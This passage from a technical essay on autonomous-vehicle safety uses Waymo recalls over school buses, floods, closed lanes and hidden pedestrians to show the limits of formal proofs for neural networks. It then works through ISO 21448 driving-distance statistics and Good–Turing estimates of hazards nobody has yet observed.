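Waymo designed its self-driving cars to stop for school buses with flashing red lights and to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. These two features conflicted, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus drove on while its lights were still flashing, because the software had calculated that they might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.

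The feature for priority vehicles had not caused this behaviour before a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. The first known event was on 22 September. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the problem but no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November so that staying stopped for the bus took priority, and filed the recall on 10 December.

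The missing rule about which feature takes priority was an insufficiency of specification, and it was probably already there, unnoticed, before August. A proof that the network detects school buses would not have revealed it, since the cars had already responded to the buses. Revealing it would have required a proof that the planning software keeps the car's speed at zero for as long as the lights flash, whatever the system predicts about the bus. That proof would be more manageable than one about camera images because it involves only a few variables, but a developer would still have needed to think of the requirement.

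The update may not have solved the problem. NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it had in November 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update. NTSB is also investigating several incidents with school buses in Austin, including one in January 2026.

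### Floodwater and closed freeway lanes

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The public description is consistent with either an insufficiency of specification, if the software was required only to slow down, or a performance insufficiency, if it was required to stop.

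Waymo recalled 3,791 cars. As an interim remedy, it used weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. This is the same kind of measure as switching off a function outside the proved rectangle in the worked example, and it depends on predicting where floods will occur.

The freeway recalls show that a known condition can keep causing trouble. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases in which Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones. In Phoenix in April, cars drove past signs closing a ramp in six cases. In the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, cars drove between the cones closing a lane in the other seven. There, the software had failed to recognise the zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. By 29 June, all 3,871 affected vehicles capable of driverless operation had new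 software, and Waymo had resumed freeway trips.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo cars entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, and three times on 9 November. The last three entries came after another software update, which Waymo had made on 6 November to reduce exposure to closed lanes, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these 11 events. California banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. The new recall covers 4,488 cars, and Waymo was still working on a permanent fix.

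The causes in autumn may have differed from those in spring, but "closed lane" covers many concrete scenarios, and fixing some of them does not move the rest to Area 1. A police car can also close a road without cones. Rivers describes a Waymo that briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock.

A useful proof would have needed something different for each of these hazards:

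| Event | Inputs in the domain | Property | Link to the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | People pushing bicycles away from a crosswalk | The predicted paths include crossing the road | The car brakes before the paths meet |
| School buses | Every prediction about a bus with flashing lights | The speed command stays at zero | The brakes hold the car |
| Floodwater | Deep water on faster roads | The planned path ends before the water | The car detects the water early enough to stop |
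| Closed lanes | All ways of closing a lane, including signs, cones and police cars | No planned path enters the lane, even to avoid another hazard | The car has another safe option, such as stopping |

None of these properties is local robustness. The domain in the last row is also hard to define, because nobody has a complete list of the ways to close a lane.

### People hidden from view

A car can be unsafe even if its neural network interprets every image correctly. *What's Really Different with AI?* gives the hypothetical example of a car approaching a row of parked vehicles as a pedestrian is about to step out from between two of them. The operational design domain includes pedestrians and parked vehicles, but nobody has specified that parked vehicles can hide pedestrians. The triggering condition is a pedestrian in a hidden area, and the hazardous behaviour is following the lane too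 fast to stop.

Suppose a verifier has proved that the network detects every pedestrian who is visible. The car is travelling at 50 km/h when someone steps out 10 metres ahead. The network detects the person in the first image, and the car starts braking 0.2 seconds later at 7 m/s². It still hits the person at about 34 km/h. The network has satisfied its property, but the car needed a limit on its speed *v*:

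*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *d*,

where *t* is the reaction time, *a* the deceleration and *d* the distance to the nearest place where someone could be hidden. With these numbers, the limit is about 38 km/h. A larger verified domain or a more accurate network would not provide it, because the missing requirement concerns people who aren't in the image.

In a similar collision on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NHTSA, which opened an investigation, the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo reported minor injuries. The collision alone does not show that Waymo lacked a requirement for hidden pedestrians, because even a slow, careful car cannot always stop in time when a child runs out.

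Another Waymo recall is a clearer example. Claims Journal reports that a car followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, then something temporarily hid the officer, and a collision followed. A network that reports no officer in an image where none is visible is correct. The car also needs a rule that an instruction to stop remains in force when the officer disappears from view, and a property about single images can't express that rule. Waymo completed a software update for this problem on 6 November 2026.

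### What writing a property can expose

Supporters of formal methods can reply that formal specification is good at finding these gaps, because writing a property forces an engineer to state assumptions that would otherwise remain implicit. An engineer who writes "for every visible pedestrian" may notice the word "visible" and ask about pedestrians who are not visible. This would happen before any verifier runs, and it would be useful even if the proof later failed.

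The school buses are the best case for this view. In a simplified form, the two rules were:

- If a school bus has stopped with its red lights flashing, the car's speed must be zero.
- If the car is blocking a priority vehicle, its speed must be above zero.

When the blocked vehicle is the school bus itself, no speed satisfies both rules. A program that checks rules for contradictions would find this one almost immediately, without analysing a neural network. The engineers would only have needed to write both rules in the same formal language and include school buses in each.

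Tempe is a harder case because writing a formal specification might not have exposed the error. A specification of the path prediction would have needed an entry for every class of object at every location, including pedestrians away from a crosswalk. If nobody had considered those pedestrians, the empty entry would have been easy to notice. But the NTSB describes an existing design choice to give them no explicit goal. An engineer could have copied that choice into the specification, which would then have been complete and consistent but wrong. Formalization is good at exposing missing entries and contradictions, but someone who knows traffic has to notice a bad entry.

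Developers can also get much of this benefit without a proof. *What's Really Different with AI?* recommends making assumptions explicit by defining the operating conditions, the required behaviour and the abilities the car needs. Engineers can start from scenarios described in words, before choosing numbers or deciding which parts of the car will use a neural network. In the example with the parked vehicles, this analysis leads to a requirement to respond to hidden pedestrians, and then to one to label hidden areas in the training data.

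### Hazard analysis and scenario search

Hazard analysis starts from the vehicle's behaviour. In one common method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts list the commands a controller can give and ask when each would be dangerous to give, to withhold, to give too early or too late, or to end too soon. For braking, the last question leads quite directly to a car that stops for a school bus and then drives on. The method doesn't require a list of weather conditions or a set of images, but the analysts still have to imagine why the car might release its brakes, and it's easy to pick the right question after a recall has revealed the problem.

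STPA can produce more scenarios than a team can examine. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, note that only a small share of these scenarios are edge cases, rare situations at the boundaries of the operational design domain. They propose generating more edge cases with language models that run on a laptop. One model writes a scenario from the system's requirements and descriptions of the system and its environment. A second model criticises the scenario so that the first can improve it. A simulator runs the result and measures how the system performed. The program then either varies a scenario that exposed a weakness or tries something new. Finally, it groups the results to identify weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them.

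Hodge and colleagues report that this finds more edge cases and hazards than baseline methods. Language models also have an advantage over a search through fixed parameters, which can't add a school bus if nobody has included one. A model's training text mentions school buses, police officers and floods, so it may suggest them even if the system's documents omit them. This could turn an unidentified scenario into a known one, which a proof over a declared set of inputs does not do by itself. The simulator must be able to represent the suggestion, though, and a scenario with only obstacles, waypoints and goals can't represent a bus's flashing lights.

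The search also needs a way to recognise a failure. Hodge and colleagues give minimum distance to obstacles and time limits for a task as examples of safety requirements. If a search used only those two measures, a car that drove past a stopped school bus without touching anyone would pass, and would score better on time than a car that waited. In the 2025 recall, Waymo knew of no collisions, so a search that counted only collisions would have missed the problem too. A language model might generate the suggestion that the car should have waited, but an engineer would have to turn that suggestion into a requirement before a simulator or a verifier could test it.

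## Emergency braking and the distance that must be driven

Waymo discovered that its requirements were incomplete after its cars were already carrying passengers. Under ISO 21448, developers must limit this kind of risk before release, often by driving a long distance without a hazardous event. A formal proof can shorten that distance, but only if the developer also changes where the test cars drive.

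An annex to the standard calculates the required driving distance for an automatic emergency brake. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) analysed this example in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* and looked for ways to reduce the distance.

### A limit taken from rear-end collisions

The hazardous behaviour in the example is needless braking, which can cause a rear-end collision. The acceptance criterion is that the system must not brake needlessly more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. This is cautious, because most needless braking doesn't end in a collision. Suppose that human drivers have one rear-end collision per 10 million km. This invented rate is the limit *A*.

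The calculation assumes that needless braking follows a Poisson distribution, which means that events occur independently and at a constant average rate. If the true rate is *A*, the probability of driving a distance *D* without an event is e^(−*AD*). The developer chooses *D* so that a brake worse than the limit has at most a small probability α of passing:

e^(−*AD*) ≤ α, so *D* ≥ −ln(α)/*A*.

With α = 0.05, or 95% confidence, −ln(α) is about 3, and the validation target is 30 million km without needless braking. ISO 21448 doesn't prescribe a confidence level. Its example uses only 67%, which would require 11 million km, while 99% would require 46 million. Betschinske and colleagues give the ratio of the 99% distance to the 67% distance as 4.6, but the formula gives about 4.2.

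A single event fails the test, and the developer can't make up for it by driving further, because that would give a bad brake a second chance to pass by luck. A test designed from the start to allow one event requires 47 million km. Even a brake that acts needlessly half as often as the limit allows has only a 22% chance of completing 30 million km without an event.

The Poisson assumption also depends on the routes driven. If a steel bridge triggers the brake on every crossing, test cars that never cross it will not record the problem, while a commuter who uses the bridge may experience needless braking every day.

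### Thirty million kilometres or 3.9 million

Suppose a proof rules out needless braking by the whole car in a verified domain, and 13% of driving lies outside it, as in the worked example. If the rate outside is *r*, the rate over all driving is 0.13*r*. The car therefore meets the limit if *r* is at most *A*/0.13, or one event per 1.3 million km.

| Where the test cars drive | Total distance | Distance outside the verified domain |
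|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 30 million km | 3.9 million km |
| Only outside the verified domain | 3.9 million km | 3.9 million km |

The proof doesn't reduce the distance the cars must drive in ordinary traffic. Only 13% of that driving tests the unproved part, so they still need 30 million km to collect 3.9 million useful km. Driving only where the proof doesn't apply reduces the distance.

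This is an extreme form of importance sampling, in which testers choose dangerous conditions more often than they occur naturally and give each event less weight to correct for this. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate crash rates in an environment that combines natural and adversarial traffic. Testers normally have to include every condition in which a hazard might occur, but a proof lets them leave out the verified domain because it shows that the hazard rate there is zero.

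Betschinske and colleagues found no published road test that used importance sampling to justify a shorter distance. In practice, cars that have to find thick fog will drive many kilometres that don't count towards that distance.

### When the shorter distance is valid

The developer has to estimate the 13% from data, so it is uncertain. Suppose 143 of 1,100 randomly chosen moments, each from a different drive, lie outside the verified domain. The true share could plausibly be as high as 15%. If the developer allows an error probability of 2.5% for this estimate and 2.5% for the driving test, the required distance rises from 3.9 to about 5.5 million km.

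The tests must also be representative of the unproved part. If that part consists of thick fog and strong glare, driving 3.9 million km in fog provides no evidence about how the system performs in glare. Reichenbächer and colleagues note that the standard requires verification and validation to cover the possible scenario space representatively.

A wrongly drawn boundary is more dangerous. In the worked example, reflections occur in 3% of driving, but the developer did not know about them and measured the unproved share as 10%. Suppose reflections are the only cause of needless braking and trigger it once per 100,000 km of reflective road. The overall rate is then three times the limit. A test of 30 million km in ordinary traffic would produce about nine events, with about a 1 in 8,000 chance of none. A test confined to the unproved 10% would never include a reflection, so the car would certainly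 pass.

The 26 million km that the proof seems to make unnecessary therefore have a use: they can reveal mistakes about where the proof applies.

The proof must also cover the whole vehicle. If it covers only the camera network, a false radar echo might still trigger the brake inside the verified domain. Suppose the developer reserves half of the permitted rate for such events. That leaves only half for driving outside the domain, so the test distance there doubles to 7.8 million km. Showing by driving that events inside the domain stay within the reserved half would take another 52 million km there. The total would be about twice the original 30 million km, so the shorter test makes sense only if the developer has other strong evidence about the rest of the vehicle.

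### Objects on the road and missed detections

The standard also contains a calculation with a more natural place for a proof. It comes from Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, and concerns the opposite hazard, a car that fails to brake for a stationary object. They split the collision rate into two factors:

collisions per km ≤ objects per km × probability of missing an object.

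In the example, the car encounters fewer than one object per 100 km and fails to detect fewer than one in 1,000 of them. The collision rate is therefore below one per 100,000 km. If the two estimates have error probabilities α₁ and α₂, the confidence in the result is at least 1 − (α₁ + α₂).

The car measures its distance to an object several times as it approaches, but Vaicenavicius and colleagues don't assume that the errors are independent. They use the fact that the probability of missing the object every time can't exceed the probability of missing it at the distance where a miss is least likely.

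With an error probability of 2.5% for the second factor, the developer needs about 3,690 approaches without a miss. At one object per 100 km, collecting them in ordinary traffic would take 369,000 km, more than the 300,000 km needed for a direct test at 95% confidence. Splitting the rate helps only if the developer can obtain the approaches with less driving, for example on a test track. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) similarly notes that, for its own model, using accident data to estimate separate parameters gives a less certain prediction than estimating the accident rate directly from the same data.

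A proof affects the second factor, the chance that the car misses an object, but not how often objects lie on the road. If the proof rules out misses for all but 13% of objects, the car is allowed to miss up to 0.77% of the remaining ones, and about 480 approaches are enough to show that it stays within this limit.

The 13% must be a share of objects here, which may be very different from the share of kilometres. If most debris falls during storms outside the verified domain, 13% of the driving could contain 40% of the objects, and the developer would need about 1,480 approaches. Reichenbächer and colleagues report that the standard requires developers to account for such dependence between scenarios and triggering conditions when they use exposure to argue that the risk is lower.

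Needless braking can be split similarly into false predictions of a collision and the probability that the braking logic acts on one. The second part is a good candidate for a proof if the logic uses only a few numbers.

### Ten ways to reduce the driving

Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to shorten the road test. Formal proof is not one of them, but it could support several.

| Approach | Source of the saving | Main difficulty |
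|---|---|---|
| Split the limit on harm | Much needless braking is harmless | The factors may depend on each other |
| Split the hazardous behaviour | Precursors are more frequent | Estimates from an older system may not apply |
| Use redundant channels | Each channel has an easier target | Channels may share a weakness |
| Lower the confidence | A larger α shortens the test | The developer has to justify the extra uncertainty |
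| Test sequentially | The team can stop when the evidence is sufficient | A shorter minimum distance means rejecting many good systems |
| Use Bayesian statistics | Earlier knowledge counts as evidence | There is no standard way to express it as a probability |
| Choose demanding routes | More events occur per kilometre | The correction for natural traffic is unproven |
| Analyse extreme values | Near-events help predict rare ones | Results depend on how one measures "near" |
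| Replay recorded drives | The cars don't have to drive again | Old recordings may not match new sensors |
| Test selected scenarios | Scenarios replace kilometres | There is no agreed threshold for sufficient coverage |

The first approach can shorten the test distance more than the proof can. If another car is following closely in one in ten cases of needless braking, and half of those cases end in a collision, the acceptable rate of needless braking is 20 times the acceptable rate of collisions. The test distance then falls from 30 million to 1.5 million km. The developer still needs evidence for both fractions, which may change if the system affects how closely other cars follow.

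Redundancy can reduce the testing needed even further. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes the safety work behind BMW's first Level 3 system, gives a simplified example in which a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians respectively. If their failures are independent, the estimated probability that the car doesn't react is about 1 in 90,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing only the complete car would take about 100,000 successful stops.

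However, a single unknown condition could invalidate this result. If heavy spray blinds all three sensors in 1 out of 10,000 encounters, the car fails about ten times as often as estimated. There would be a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 test encounters included the spray.

A developer might also use the proof as prior evidence in a Bayesian calculation, but *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that other evidence helps only if it justifies very strong prior beliefs. Suppose the developer believes with some probability that the brake never acts needlessly, and otherwise assumes the worst case, needless braking just above the allowed rate. Reaching 95% confidence still takes 29 million km with a prior probability of 50%, and 7.5 million km with 90%. But a proof that covers 87% of driving doesn't justify an 87% belief that the hazard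 is absent, because the hazard may be in the other 13%.

Betschinske and colleagues conclude that no approach can fully replace road testing. They expect tests of selected scenarios to become more important, but developers will probably still need road data to check whether the selection is complete.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

A long drive without an event puts an upper bound on the rate of a hazard, but it doesn't show how many kinds of situation remain undiscovered. In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, Gansch and Adee (2023) use the term "ontological uncertainty" for relevant things that are completely missing from a model. Their example is a model of two planets that fails because there is a third. They argue that developers of automated vehicles can never dismiss this uncertainty and should estimate before release how much of it remains.

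Good–Turing estimation offers one way to do this. According to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023), it goes back to the work of Alan Turing and Irving J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. It estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a kind that nobody has recorded:

share of future events that are of new kinds ≈ kinds seen exactly once / all recorded events.

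Suppose a fleet records 2,000 triggering events in which the brake system falsely predicts a collision. Engineers sort them by cause, such as manhole covers, steel bridges and exhaust steam, and find 40 causes that occurred only once. The estimated share of future events with new causes is then 40/2,000, or about 2%. If the engineers remove one recorded event at random, the chance that its cause doesn't appear among the remaining events is exactly 40 in 2,000. The chance that the next event on the road has a cause not yet in the records is about the same.

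The estimate has a margin of error. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes a bound that holds for any distribution. For 2,000 events, the unseen share is at most 3.9 percentage points above its expected value, with 95% confidence. A cautious developer would therefore have to allow for about 6% instead of 2%, plus any error in the estimate itself. The actual error is often much smaller. In simulations with two distributions, *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) found that the estimate closely followed the true value.

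The method assumes that the events are independent draws from a distribution that doesn't change. A new city, season or software update can change the distribution, and a single storm can produce 30 events that aren't independent. The fleet must also detect the events, because a car that drives past a school bus without registering anything unusual adds nothing to the records.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as a kind, and this choice can greatly change the result. Engineers who treat glare as one kind may have seen it 300 times, but if they divide it by angle, road surface and traffic, many of those 300 events become the only one of their kind. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows this with data from motion sensors worn on the body. Dividing 14 activities by sensor tilt and movement intensity produced 78 states, and a larger share of the data then belonged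 to rarely seen states. With even finer divisions, about 95% belonged to states with fewer than five observations. That figure doesn't carry over to driving, but a developer could easily get a reassuring 2% by using broad categories.

Broad categories can also hide an unknown cause. *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (Adee, 2023) describes a statistical search of LiDAR data that identified traffic density as a triggering condition missing from the initial expert model. A Good–Turing estimate based on the original categories would have counted the events triggered by traffic density as known.

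### Many rare hazards

*Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, by the safety researcher Koopman, is mainly about heavy-tailed distributions, in which a huge number of rare events together carry too much risk to ignore. Koopman compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots. A sample of a million tickets will probably contain no jackpot, although the jackpot matters most.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 kinds of hazard each cause needless braking once per billion km. Together they cause one event per million km, ten times the limit. In 30 million km, the test cars would meet about 30 hazards, almost all different. Even if the engineers repaired every one perfectly, the rate would fall by only 3%. Reaching the limit this way would take about 2.3 billion km. Koopman's earlier post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), makes this argument against relying only on test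 driving and fixing each failure that occurs.

More ordinary driving reveals rare scenarios slowly because, as *Dash2Sim* (2026) notes, each additional fleet hour mostly contains common ones. Simulation may also miss them, since *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) reports that models of human drivers tend to fit normal behaviour but drastically underestimate rare, safety-critical situations.

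Good–Turing estimation works well for heavy-tailed distributions, so this is not a failure of the method. Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2014), in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme*, show that the ratio between the estimate and the true value approaches 1 as the data grow. In the example with 1,000 hazards, nearly every one of the 30 events would be the only one of its kind, so the estimate would correctly indicate that almost every future event will be new.

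The unseen share is hard to reduce. Suppose the 2,000 false predictions have 80 different causes, 40 of them seen only once. If the causes follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed pattern, the formulas of Ben-Hamou and colleagues predict about 33 new causes in the next 2,000 events. The unseen share would fall only from 2% to 1.4%. Lowering it to 0.2% would take 200,000 events, 100 times as many as the fleet has recorded.

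Even a small share of events with new causes can also exceed the acceptance criterion. If the fleet recorded its 2,000 events in 10 million km, a new cause appears about every 250,000 km. To meet the criterion, the brake may act on at most one in 40 (2.5%) of these new false predictions. The developer can't measure this share for unseen causes, but could check how the brake responded the first time each of the 80 known causes appeared. Even if it never braked in those 80 cases, the upper 95% confidence limit would be 3.7%, above the required 2.5%. The causes that appear first also tend to be the common ones, so they may be a poor guide to the rest.

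### New causes inside the verified domain

A proof can cover causes that nobody has identified, as the fog proof also covered smoke, so fewer new causes matter. Suppose the developer checks the 40 events with causes seen only once and finds that ten lie entirely inside the verified domain. The same reasoning as before then gives 30/2,000, so about 1.5% of future events will have a new cause and not be covered by the proof. Another 0.5% will have new causes, but the proof rules out needless braking in them.

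This directly measures how much a proof protects against unidentified scenarios, but it requires the developer to check which recorded inputs lie in the verified domain, and developers cannot yet do that for most camera networks.
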